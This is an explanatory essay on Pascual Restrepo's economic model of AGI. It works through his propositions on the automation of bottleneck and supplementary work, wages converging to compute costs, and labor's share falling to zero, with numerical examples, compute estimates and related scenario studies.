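# Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed": a model of work, wages and growth under AGI

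## What the paper asks and how its model is built

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what would happen to wages and economic growth if computers could do every kind of valuable work and the supply of computing power kept growing. The paper is theoretical. Restrepo assumes both conditions and derives eleven propositions from a small set of equations. He presents no new data and doesn't forecast when the conditions might be met.

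Restrepo uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for the knowledge of how to turn raw computing power, or compute, into any kind of useful work. As compute expands in an economy with that knowledge, he concludes that:

1. The economy automates all "bottleneck" work, the work that growth cannot do without.
2. People may keep some "supplementary" work, which growth can do without, entirely to themselves.
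3. Output becomes a simple sum of what compute contributes and what labor contributes, and it grows because compute grows.
4. Wages converge to the value of the computing resources it would take to reproduce the worker's output.
5. Labor's share of national income converges to zero.

The paper began as a contribution to a conference on transformative AI held by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The economists Andrey Fradkin, who attended the conference, and Seth Benzell discuss the paper in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They say participants had to accept that AGI would arrive and do economics from there. Restrepo's premise that AGI arrives therefore came partly from the organizers, which is a reason for caution in reading it as a prediction.

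The paper has two main versions. Restrepo's conference draft, *We Wont be Missed* (2025), is dated July 4 and uses the term "accessory work" for work that growth does not require. The October 22 revision changes the term to "supplementary work", adds an appendix of proofs, and reworks an account of the transition to AGI that was marked as preliminary in the July draft. The abstract's five results are the same in both. NBER circulated the revision as Restrepo's Working Paper 34423, *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

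*We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is also chapter 9 of Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), from the University of Chicago Press. The publisher's contents page lists an accompanying comment by Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian. A British bookseller gave September 21, 2026 as the hardback's publication date, so the book should be out by now, although NBER still labels the text a preliminary draft on its web page for the chapter.

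In the October version, Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, since May 9, 2025. The council began with ten economic thinkers, who advise the company on AI's effects on labor markets, growth and the wider economy, as Hendrick (2025) reports in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. Anton Korinek, one of the book's three editors, is another member. Because an AI company has an interest in people taking AGI seriously, the affiliation bears more on the choice of premises than on the algebra, which anyone can check.

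### The task framework

Restrepo builds on the work of labor economists who, for about twenty years, have described production as a list of tasks and asked who or what performs each one. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, used this approach to explain what computers had done to jobs. They argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as a bookkeeper's sums, and make workers more productive in nonroutine problem-solving and complex communication, such as a manager's negotiations. On this account, the same machine can hurt one worker and help another, depending on the tasks each does.

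Acemoglu and Autor, in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), turned the idea into a general model in which the market assigns workers' skills to tasks. New technology can let machines take over tasks that people used to do. In the older approach, technology only made some group of workers more productive and could not take over their tasks.

Daron Acemoglu and Restrepo then added a second force, the creation of new tasks, in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). Automation pushes labor out of existing tasks and tends to lower its share of income. New tasks, in which people start with an advantage over machines, can restore that share. Whether labor's share falls depends on which process is faster.

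Restrepo keeps the core of this framework in the AGI paper. There is still a list of tasks, and the economy still assigns each one to people or machines according to what yields the most output. He makes four changes:

- Compute takes the place of capital. Fradkin points out that the model has no other capital to speak of.
- The rule that combines tasks into output can take almost any form, where earlier task models usually committed to a particular formula.
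- Every task becomes automatable sooner or later.
- New tasks no longer protect labor. The list covers all valuable work, so a task that people have yet to take up is already on it, and computers will be able to do that one too.

The last two changes matter most. In the 2018 model, the race could go on forever. Here Restrepo assumes that machines eventually learn every event, and he asks how much people can still earn.

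### The equations

Let ω (omega) stand for one kind of work, such as driving a truck or setting a bone. The economy can do a given amount of it, X(ω), in two ways:

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω)

L(ω) is the number of people doing the work, with units chosen so that one person produces one unit. Q(ω) is the compute devoted to it. The compute requirement α(ω) is the amount of compute that replaces one person. Suppose a task has a requirement of 10 and is assigned three people and 20 units of compute. The compute does the work of two people, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5. If computers cannot do the task at all, α is infinite, the second term is zero and the total is 3.

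Within a task, people and computers are perfect substitutes, so the model has no term for a doctor who diagnoses better with a computer's help. It can represent such a case only by splitting the job into separate tasks, such as reading the scan and talking to the patient, where more of one makes the other more valuable.

The production function, F, turns the quantities of all the tasks into total output Y. Restrepo assumes only that more of any task means more output, that F is smooth and concave, and that it has constant returns to scale, so doubling every task doubles output. Concavity means, among other things, that if the other tasks are held fixed, each extra unit of a task adds no more output than the one before. A simple example is Y = √(X₁·X₂). With 4 units of each task, output is 4, and with 8 of each it is 8. With 8 of one and 4 of the other, it is only about 5.7.

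The model limits both labor and compute. There are H(s) people with each skill s, and each skill covers a separate set of tasks. If ten nurses can do both bedside care and record-keeping, the number doing care plus the number doing records cannot exceed ten. The possible cases range from every skill fitting a single task to everyone being able to do every task. Compute can go to any task, as long as the total used does not exceed the economy's supply, Q.

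Finally, markets are competitive. Compute and labor go where they produce the most, and each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it.

### The two premises

In this model, technology can improve through better algorithms, which lower the compute requirements, or through more hardware, which raises Q. Restrepo makes one assumption about each kind of improvement.

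Premise 1 is that the economy develops AGI. For every task, α reaches a finite value by some date and then settles at a final value. The dates can differ between tasks, so AGI need not arrive all at once. The final value can be enormous but is always above zero, so every task still takes some compute. The premise doesn't require superintelligence, which Restrepo describes as AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds human ability.

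Restrepo anticipates two objections to the idea that compute can do all human work. The first is that some work is physical. He assumes that computers can control machines and, where necessary, lets Q stand for a bundle of compute and energy. (Benzell suggests thinking of Q as robots.) The second is that some work seems to need a human being. Restrepo answers that enough compute can make up for the lack of human contact. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. If people do place extra value on human contact, the model represents this as a high α. That reply works if a finite amount of compute can make up for the lost value, which is a contestable assumption.

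Premise 2 says that compute is finite at every moment but grows without bound. Restrepo supports it with estimates that the world's computers could together perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. He puts current capacity at 10²¹, from an estimate made in 2023, and cites a possible long-run figure of 10⁵⁴. His estimates for one human brain range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, which would make the 2023 stock of computers equal to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Even 10⁵⁴ is a ceiling, so the premise is not literally true, but Restrepo notes that his results only need compute to become large enough. He takes the growth of compute as given and does not model decisions to invest in it.

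### Possible does not mean worthwhile

Premise 1 is that computers could do everything, which doesn't mean that they will. Compute used for one task is unavailable for another, and this opportunity cost determines what the economy actually automates.

Suppose it takes 500 units of compute to replace an hour of a gardener's work, and each unit would add 0.10 to output in its best alternative use. Automating the hour then gives up 50 of output elsewhere. If the hour of gardening adds 30 to output, automating it lowers total output by 20, so the gardener keeps the job even though a machine could do it. If the hour adds 80, automating it raises total output by 30. In general, automation raises output when the marginal product of the task exceeds α times the marginal product of compute, where α is the compute needed to replace a unit of labor in that task (500 in this example).

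So a gardener's position can change if gardening becomes more valuable or other uses of compute become less valuable, even when the technology of gardening stays the same. Restrepo's distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work addresses which tasks become valuable enough to attract compute as the economy grows.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a task a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the quantity of the task or its marginal product (the output added by one more unit of the task) also grows without limit. He suggests food and shelter, energy, infrastructure, science, decision-making, logistics, national security and policing as examples.

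A task is supplementary if there is at least one way for output to grow without limit while both the quantity of the task and its marginal product stay below some ceiling. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and judicial work as examples, and adds that the work of academic economists may be another. People would value these things but would not treat a smaller supply as a crisis.

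The definitions are exact opposites, so every task is one or the other. The examples are much less certain. Restrepo calls them illustrative because the boundary depends on what future people want and what problems they face. Some still look doubtful. For example, it is hard to see why a growing economy would need ever more policing but could function with a fixed number of judges. Restrepo's July draft also listed religious and civic organizations and nature preservation as accessory, but he left them out of the October version.

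With an explicit production function, tasks can be classified without relying on intuition. The test is to hold a task at a fixed amount while the other tasks expand. If output stops growing, the task is a bottleneck. If output grows without limit, the classification depends on the fixed task's marginal product. The task is supplementary if its marginal product stays below a ceiling, and a bottleneck if its marginal product rises without limit no matter how the other tasks expand.

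The natural place to try this is the function economists use most, which has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Acemoglu and Autor use it to combine the work of high-skill and low-skill labor. For a list of tasks with weights aᵢ it reads:

F = [ Σ aᵢ·Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Near zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At infinity they are interchangeable. At σ = 1 the formula takes a different form, known as Cobb-Douglas, of which √(X₁·X₂) is an example. In every case the marginal product of task i is:

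aᵢ·(F/Xᵢ)^(1/σ)

If Xᵢ stays fixed while F grows without limit, the ratio F/Xᵢ and any positive power of it also grow without limit. The marginal product therefore has no ceiling for any finite σ. (When σ is below 1, output cannot grow without limit while the task stays fixed, so the task is a bottleneck for a simpler reason.) Every task in such an economy is a bottleneck, including tasks that substitute for each other quite easily.

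Supplementary work needs a different kind of function, one that puts a ceiling on what the task can be worth. Here is one:

F = X₁ + 2·X₁·X₂/(X₁+X₂)

Task 1 can be thought of as energy and task 2 as live music. Music is supplementary because its marginal product, 2·X₁²/(X₁+X₂)², can approach 2 but never exceed it. Energy is a bottleneck because, if X₁ stays fixed, output can never exceed 3·X₁ however much music people play.

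The table compares this economy with one where σ = 2 and F = (√X₁+√X₂)². In both, music stays at one unit while energy grows. The last column for each economy gives music's share of income.

| Energy (X₁) | σ = 2: output | Marginal product of music | Music's share | Ceiling: output | Marginal product of music | Music's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9.1% | 102 | 1.96 | 1.9% |
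| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1.0% | 10,002 | 2.00 | 0.02% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,002,001 | 1,001 | 0.1% | 1,000,002 | 2.00 | 0.0002% |

Once energy is plentiful, the two economies produce almost the same output, and music shrinks to a tiny share of income in both. But a musician's work becomes hundreds of times more valuable in the σ = 2 economy, while in the other it levels off at twice its original value.

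This determines whether a person or a machine plays the music. Suppose one unit of compute produces one unit of energy, and replacing the musician takes 1,000 units of compute. In the σ = 2 economy, automating music becomes worthwhile once energy passes one million units. In the economy with a ceiling, it never does, because it would mean giving up more than 1,000 units of output to gain less than 2. Supplementary work can still be automated, though. If replacing the musician in this second economy took only 1.5 units of compute, machines would start playing once energy passed about 7 units.

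### Two disputes about the word "bottleneck"

Benzell's understanding is that, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ, work is a bottleneck when σ is 1 or less and accessory when σ is above 1. This is wrong by Restrepo's definitions, as the σ = 2 columns show. Economists care about the cutoff at 1 for a different reason, which is that it determines how a fixed task's share of income changes as everything else expands. The share rises when σ is below 1, stays constant when σ is 1, and falls toward zero when σ is above 1. A task can lose almost all of its share and still become valuable enough to automate.

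The July draft may have contributed to the confusion. In it, Restrepo wrote that if a bottleneck task were held fixed, its price would rise to exorbitant levels, "capturing an expanding share of output". He removed the quoted words in October, so the explanation now matches the formal definition.

Fradkin comes closer to the formal condition when he describes the distinction in terms of satiation. The world needs only so many live performances, he says, but there is always more of the universe to explore. Benzell did not see the connection at first, but then agreed that a task can't be a bottleneck once people have had enough of it. Satiation is one way to get a ceiling on marginal value, but not the only one. The energy and music economy has a ceiling even though an extra performance always adds something.

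The other dispute is about the word "bottleneck". Fradkin reports that one of the key comments at the conference was that Restrepo should rename it. Most people there used the word for a small step in a process that AI cannot complete without a person, such as supplying a bank account number. Restrepo uses it for work so necessary to growth that compute eventually takes it on, and his example was AI exploring space. The complaint is fair, because the two meanings suggest opposite things about jobs. He replaced "accessory" in the revision but kept "bottleneck".

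## Deriving output, wages and labor's share

Restrepo's first five propositions describe where the economy ends up once AGI exists and compute is plentiful. An economy with two tasks and two workers is enough to check all five.

The two tasks are energy and repairs. Output is √(X₁·X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of energy and repair work, so both tasks are bottlenecks. One worker can only produce energy and the other can only do repairs. Replacing the energy worker takes 1 unit of compute (α₁ = 1), while replacing the repairer takes 4 (α₂ = 4). Before AGI, each worker does one unit of work, output is 1, and each worker earns their marginal product, 0.5.

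### Proposition 1: compute enters every bottleneck

Proposition 1 is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. A task counts as automated when computers do at least part of it, even if people still do the rest.

The proof first shows that output must grow without limit as compute, Q, does. The economy could always produce without workers and split its compute evenly between the tasks. In the example, that would produce Q/2 units of energy and Q/8 units of repairs, so output would be √(Q/2 · Q/8) = Q/4. The best plan produces at least this much.

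Suppose that people alone did some bottleneck task forever. Because the number of people is limited, the quantity of the task would stay below a ceiling, and by the definition of a bottleneck, its marginal product would rise without limit. But automating a unit of the task costs α times the marginal product of compute, which adding compute never raises once algorithms have settled. The task would eventually be worth more than it costs to automate, and moving compute into it would raise output. Supplementary work can remain unautomated because its marginal product may level off before it reaches that cost.

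In the example, all compute goes into energy at first. When Q = 1, another unit of repairs would add about 0.71 to output, but the 4 units of compute needed to produce it add about 1.41 in energy, so using compute for repairs isn't yet worthwhile. As energy becomes more plentiful, an extra unit of repairs adds more to output, while extra compute used for energy adds less. When Q = 3, a unit of repairs and the 4 units of compute needed to produce it would each add 1, and from then on some compute goes into repairs as well.

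### Why comparative advantage does not prevent this

This seems to contradict the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo's argument that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods. Restrepo borrows the phrase "a country of geniuses in a data center" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asks why that country would not specialize too. A unit of compute replaces a whole energy worker but only a quarter of a repairer, so it might seem best to use compute for energy and leave repairs to people.

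With 95 units of compute, that plan yields 96 units of energy, one unit of repairs and an output of about 9.8. If the economy instead puts 49 units of compute into energy and 46 into repairs, it gets 50 units of energy, 12.5 of repairs and an output of 25. In the slides for his conference talk, Restrepo makes the same point with bread and wine. If AI makes only bread and people make only wine, the world has plenty of bread and hardly any wine.

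Ricardo's theory allows for this. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's original example of two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes, but the other need not. A large enough country makes both goods, and its costs determine the prices at which the small country trades. People in an economy with AGI are in the same position as the small country.

Benzell and Fradkin introduce the paper as a formal version of the argument that an AGI might still find it useful to trade with people, as people might with ants, because its time and resources have other uses. Trade does continue in the model, which supports that argument. But the cost of compute sets the terms of trade, and they stop improving for people once compute is doing every task.

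### Proposition 2: one pool of labor and compute

Once compute is used in every task, each worker is equivalent to a fixed amount of it. The repairer does work that would otherwise take 4 units of compute, and the energy worker does work that would otherwise take 1. Together they free 5 units for other uses, so the economy produces as much as one with Q + 5 units of compute and no workers.

Output in such an economy is easy to work out. Because of constant returns to scale, it must equal some constant, A, times the total compute. A is the most that one unit of compute can produce. In the example, the best plan uses half the unit for energy and half for repairs, which gives √(1/2 · 1/8) = 1/4. Hence:

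Y = (Q + 5)/4

A repairer cannot produce energy, so the pooling works only if the best plan includes at least as much repair work as the repairer already does. Half the pool of Q + 5 goes to repairs, and that half equals the repairer's 4 units when Q = 3. When Q is below 3, output is √(1 + Q) instead, and both formulas give an output of 2 at Q = 3.

When all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's general version is:

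Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s))

H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), the skill's compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one worker in the task that requires the most compute, among those the skill covers. The formula uses that task because a worker saves the most compute there, and so earns the most. If both workers in the example could do both tasks, both would end up doing repairs. Each would count as 4 units, and output would be (Q + 8)/4 once Q reached 8.

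With AGI, the output formula changes from multiplication to addition. Before AGI, energy was worthless without repairs, so each worker depended on the other. Afterwards, each worker adds a separate amount to total output, because compute can do whichever task is in short supply. This holds for any production function that meets the model's conditions, however strongly the tasks depend on each other.

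If some work is supplementary and stays with people, output has one more term, N. The sum in the formula then covers only the skills for which computers also perform the most compute-intensive task, and N is what the remaining skills contribute. Restrepo shows that N has a ceiling. The income from work that only people do never falls as compute expands, but it must stay below the cost of automating that work, or the economy would automate it. This income therefore levels off.

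### Propositions 3 to 5: growth, wages and the labor share

In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute (Proposition 3), because the workers' 5 units become a smaller share of output as Q grows. Doubling compute from 95 to 190 raises output by 95%, and doubling it from 995 to 1,990 raises output by 99.5%.

This depends on automating the last bottleneck. If computers could never do repairs, output would remain √(1 + Q) and would grow only about half as fast as compute. With a million units of compute, output would be about 1,000, compared with about 250,000 when both tasks are automated.

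In Proposition 4, each input earns its marginal product, so a unit of compute earns A, which is 0.25 here. The energy worker also earns 0.25, and the repairer earns four times as much, or 1. These wages stay the same as the economy acquires more compute.

Compute can become abundant without becoming cheap and dragging wages down to zero, because the economy spreads new compute over every task and no single task gets saturated. One more unit of compute always produces another 0.25 of output, so a worker who saves a unit is always worth that much.

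Better algorithms also don't lower wages if they improve every task equally. Suppose both compute requirements fell by half. Each worker would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so the energy worker's wage would stay at 0.25 and the repairer's at 1. Progress concentrated in a worker's own task can lower that worker's wage. If the requirement for repairs fell from 4 to 1 and the one for energy did not change, the repairer's wage would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the energy worker's would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

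Proposition 5 is that labor's share of income goes to zero. The two wages add up to 1.25, and dividing this sum by output gives a labor share of 5/(Q + 5), which approaches zero as Q grows.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Energy worker's wage | Repairer's wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 62.5% |
| 95 | 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 995 | 250 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.5% |

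Between the first two rows, total wages rise from 1 to 1.25, even though the energy worker's wage falls by half. After that, wages stay constant and all growth in output goes to the owners of compute, so labor's share falls.

### Why nobody would miss us

The paper's title comes from its last paragraph, where Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, then adds, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

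Suppose both workers in the example cut their hours in half. Before AGI, output would fall by 50%. When Q = 95, the workers' contribution falls from 5 units of compute to 2.5, so output falls by 2.5%, from 25 to 24.375.

If only the repairer quit before AGI, output would fall from 1 to zero and the energy worker would earn nothing. If the repairer quits when Q = 95, output falls from 25 to 24, and the loss of 1 equals the repairer's wage. The energy worker still earns 0.25 and the owners of compute still earn 23.75, so nobody else is poorer. This result is stronger than the shrinking labor share because it would hold even if the repairer were highly paid.

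### Supplementary work pays a steady wage

To see what happens to supplementary work, replace repairs with live music and use the production function with a ceiling from the previous section:

F = X₁ + 2·X₁·X₂/(X₁+X₂)

Each task again has one worker, and the compute requirements are 1 for energy and 4 for music. Automating music would sacrifice at least 4 units of output and add less than 2, so the musician keeps the job even with unlimited compute.

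| Compute (Q) | Output | Energy worker's wage | Musician's wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 5.6 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 42% |
| 95 | 98.0 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 3.0% |
| 995 | 998.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.3% |

The musician's wage quadruples and then levels off just below 2, well below the cap of 4. In the long run, output is close to Q + 1 + 2, where the 1 is the energy worker's contribution in units of compute and the 2 is N, the extra term from Proposition 2.

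So a job that machines never take can still stop sharing in growth. According to the paper's abstract, wages converge to the cost of the compute that would reproduce human work. This is exactly right for the repairer but a little loose for the musician, for whom that cost is only an upper limit (Proposition 4).

The musician's pay is low in this economy because people don't value music enough to justify the compute needed to automate it. Even if the musician played only a few minutes a year, an extra hour of music would still be worth less than 2. Restrepo instead explains the low pay by saying that too many people already do this kind of work for automation to be worthwhile, which can be true but isn't the reason here.

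A supplementary worker may also have better options. If the musician could do an automated job that takes 3 units of compute, and compute still earned about 1 per unit, that job would pay about 3, and the musician would take it.

### How far away is the limit?

The labor share can't exceed human compute divided by the sum of human and machine compute. Human compute is the sum of everyone's compute-equivalent units. In the music economy with Q = 95, this limit is 5% and the actual share is 3%. To give a sense of scale, Restrepo uses the computing power of the human brain as a stand-in for a worker's compute-equivalent units.

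Restrepo's range for one brain is 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, though his passage on the labor share starts it at 10¹⁵. Using the 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ range, about 8 billion people have a total of 8×10²⁵ to 8×10²⁷, compared with 10²¹ for all computers. People therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times as much compute as machines, and the upper limit on the labor share is above 99.99%. We can't yet infer anything about wages from this limit.

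The figure of 10²¹ is also out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, with perhaps 16 million in operation. Nvidia rates one H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the total sold comes to about 4×10²² operations per second, or forty times the paper's figure. The comparison is rough because, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, the H100-equivalent unit counts peak low-precision (8-bit) operations, and chips in use can fall short of their specifications.

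The total has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held, the stock would reach roughly 53 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, or about 10²³ operations per second. Humanity would still have 800 to 80,000 times as much computing power.

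If machine compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would catch up in about seven to twelve years. But Epoch AI warns that compute cannot keep growing at its current rate "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", because annual spending on AI chips and data centers is already approaching $1 trillion.

If machines had as much compute as people, the upper limit on labor's share would still be 50%. To lower it to 5%, machines would need 19 times as much compute as people, or between 1.5×10²⁷ and 1.5×10²⁹ operations per second. That is far more than they have today but still far below the speculative ceiling of 10⁵⁴ that Restrepo cites, so his conclusion doesn't depend on getting anywhere near that ceiling.

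The weakest part of this calculation is using the brain to estimate how much compute a job requires. The requirement depends on the algorithms available for the job, and could be far below or far above what a brain uses. The calculation is useful for estimating orders of magnitude, but not for predicting when labor's share will fall.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, published by *Fortune*, mistakenly puts the computing power of all human brains combined at roughly 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is the paper's high estimate for a single brain, so the article's figure is too low by a factor of about 8 billion. The error makes little difference against a ceiling of 10⁵⁴, but it badly distorts the comparison with today's computers. If all human brains together amounted to 10¹⁸, the paper's figure of 10²¹ for computers would mean that they already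 had a thousand times humanity's computing power.

Lichtenberg also writes that, according to the paper, most human work won't be automated. Restrepo says only that the model "opens up the intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated, a sentence the article also quotes. In his slides he comes closer to the headline, writing that most jobs may remain unchanged if they are accessory. The five propositions don't specify how much work is supplementary. If none of it is, Proposition 1 implies that the economy eventually automates everything.

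## The path to AGI and the use of AI in science

How the economy reaches AGI affects wages along the way but not the long-run results. Restrepo compares two extreme paths. In a compute-binding transition, people know how to automate a task but wait until compute is plentiful enough to make it worthwhile. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is already plentiful, and firms automate a task as soon as someone discovers how.

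Restrepo makes the extra assumptions here that all work is a bottleneck, that each task's compute requirement drops in one step from infinity to its final value, and that no two tasks within a skill have the same requirement. He also assumes q-complementarity, which means that more of one input raises the marginal product of the others. The economy with energy and repairs has this property, since more energy makes an hour of repairs more valuable. Rail and road transport may not have it, because cheap trucking can make trains less valuable, and train drivers' wages could then fall before anyone automates trains.

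### Waiting for compute

The two-task economy goes through a compute-binding transition if both techniques exist from the start. The repairer's wage rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1 and the energy worker's falls from 0.5 to 0.25 until computers start doing repairs at Q = 3. Both wages then stay constant.

In this example, as in Proposition 7, no wage changes abruptly, the value of a unit of compute falls gradually, and total wages rise (from 1 to 1.25). The rise in total wages doesn't rely on q-complementarity. Each unit of compute earns only what the last unit adds to output. Because of diminishing returns, the earlier units add more than that, and the difference goes to workers. More compute makes the difference larger.

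Total wages converge to A·Σ CEU(s)·H(s), which is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 in this economy. Restrepo's Propositions 7 and 8 omit the A, which would make the limit 5. The omission looks like a slip, since his Proposition 4 includes the A.

Suppose both workers can do both jobs and move between them. At first one works in each, and both earn 0.5. As compute grows from 0 to 2, it takes over the energy job, and labor gradually shifts into repairs at the same wage. The wage then rises, reaching 1 at Q = 8, when computers start doing repairs too. Restrepo proves that a compute-binding transition always automates a skill's tasks from the lowest compute requirement to the highest. In his general account, wages dip during each shift because the value of compute is falling, but here they stay flat because the economy has only one skill.

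### Waiting for the technique

If workers again have one skill each and nobody knows how to automate repairs until Q = 24, the economy by then has 25 units of energy, one unit of repairs and an output of 5. The repairer earns 2.5 and the energy worker 0.1. At those prices, the compute needed to replace the repairer costs only 0.4, so firms adopt the technique at once and move 10.5 units of compute into repairs.

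| Compute (Q) | Output | Energy worker's wage | Repairer's wage | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 24, before the technique | 5 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 24, after the technique | 7.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Output rises by 45%, while total wages fall by more than half. The income of compute owners rises from 2.4 to 6. The energy worker gains because compute had been accumulating in that job for lack of a better use.

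Under Proposition 8, automating the last task a skill covers always cuts that skill's wage. Until then, workers with the skill earn a premium because only they can do the remaining work, and automation immediately removes that premium. Automating an earlier task can raise or lower the wage. For example, if two workers can each do both energy work and repairs, and 24 units of compute are idle, automating energy work raises their wage from 0.5 to about 1.73. Automating repairs then cuts it to 1.

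Restrepo calls this path jagged and risky, but it isn't worse for everyone. Between Q = 3 and Q = 24, the repairer earns more than on the smooth path, where the wage never exceeds 1. But the repairer may have bought a house on a wage of 2.5 that later falls, and the energy worker meanwhile earns a twenty-fifth as much as the repairer.

### How quickly will compute arrive?

In *Discussion*, their comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) expect a mixture of the two paths, in which techniques limit progress on some tasks and compute limits it on others. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes.

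One reason is that chips are improving more slowly. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. The graphics chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but as manufacturing approaches the scale of atoms, they face the same physical limits. The discussants attribute most of the improvement in language models between 2014 and 2023 to spending on more compute. Over the same period, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, and more efficient hardware added a further 45-fold increase. Without progress in algorithms or hardware, any increase in compute would raise costs proportionally.

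Epoch AI's warning about spending on chips and data centers supports the same conclusion. If compute stopped growing too early, some tasks would never be worth automating. In the two-task economy, if the stock of compute levelled off below 3, people would do repairs forever, even if the technique for automating them already existed. The discussants cite an estimate that people will remain cost-effective for decades in computer-vision tasks that machines can already do, even if the cost of automation halves every year.

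They also argue that some tasks require far more compute than others. Their example is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16%, compared with 62% for the average person, even though the models' cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold.

That example is now out of date. The best entry in the puzzles' annual contest scored 24% in 2025, using about $0.20 of compute per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the results released on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The discussants' 16% comes from a separate leaderboard, so it isn't strictly comparable with 91.25%, but the change is too large for that to matter much. The winning programs run offline, which suggests that much of the improvement came from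 better methods.

Some tasks still take far more compute than others. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, for $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, though only with a special test setup. A high compute requirement today is therefore weak evidence that the final requirement will be high. The puzzles also don't fit Restrepo's assumption that a requirement falls once and then stays constant. Requirements that fall in stages would produce an outcome between his two extremes.

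### A transition with dates

Restrepo does not date the transition to AGI. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work out three illustrative scenarios for the United States up to 2030, without assigning probabilities to them.

Their model is also built from tasks, but with a fixed elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so the tasks depend heavily on one another. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ about 62% of workers. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces a worker rather than helping one, and how many new tasks appear. Unlike Restrepo's model, theirs includes unemployment, because displaced workers have to search for jobs and cognitive wages adjust slowly.

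In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all work by 2030, or almost half of cognitive work. It does 90% of this without a worker, more than doubles productivity on it, and creates no new tasks for people. The results for 2030 are:

- GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI and is growing by 15.4% a year.
- Labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 45.2%.
- Total labor income is 0.5% higher than without AI, so nearly all the extra output goes to the owners of capital.
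- Unemployment is 11.9%.

The economist Alex Tabarrok stresses the third result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), pointing out that a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth as much as before. This happens in the long run of Restrepo's model, where labor's share goes to zero while wages hold steady.

This average combines cognitive wages that are 11.5% lower than without AI with wages in all other occupations that are 33.6% higher. The split resembles the two-task economy just before Q = 24, with office workers as the energy worker and electricians as the repairer. If the comparison holds, the electricians' premium lasts only until machines can do physical work. Korinek and colleagues say they stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out rapid progress in robotics.

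Their results also depend on how readily people supply more capital. In the main version, a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%. If supply increased by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. With a perfectly elastic supply, it would be 30.1% higher. In Restrepo's model, the supply of compute doesn't respond to its price at all, and this matters even more once AI does science.

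### AI as a scientist

Restrepo's extension adds a level of technology, Z, that multiplies all output. Scientific work raises it:

Y = Z·F(production work)

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β)·G(scientific work)

G combines scientific tasks the way F combines production tasks, with constant returns to scale. The positive number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 2, doubling the level of technology quadruples the scientific work needed to keep it growing at the same rate.

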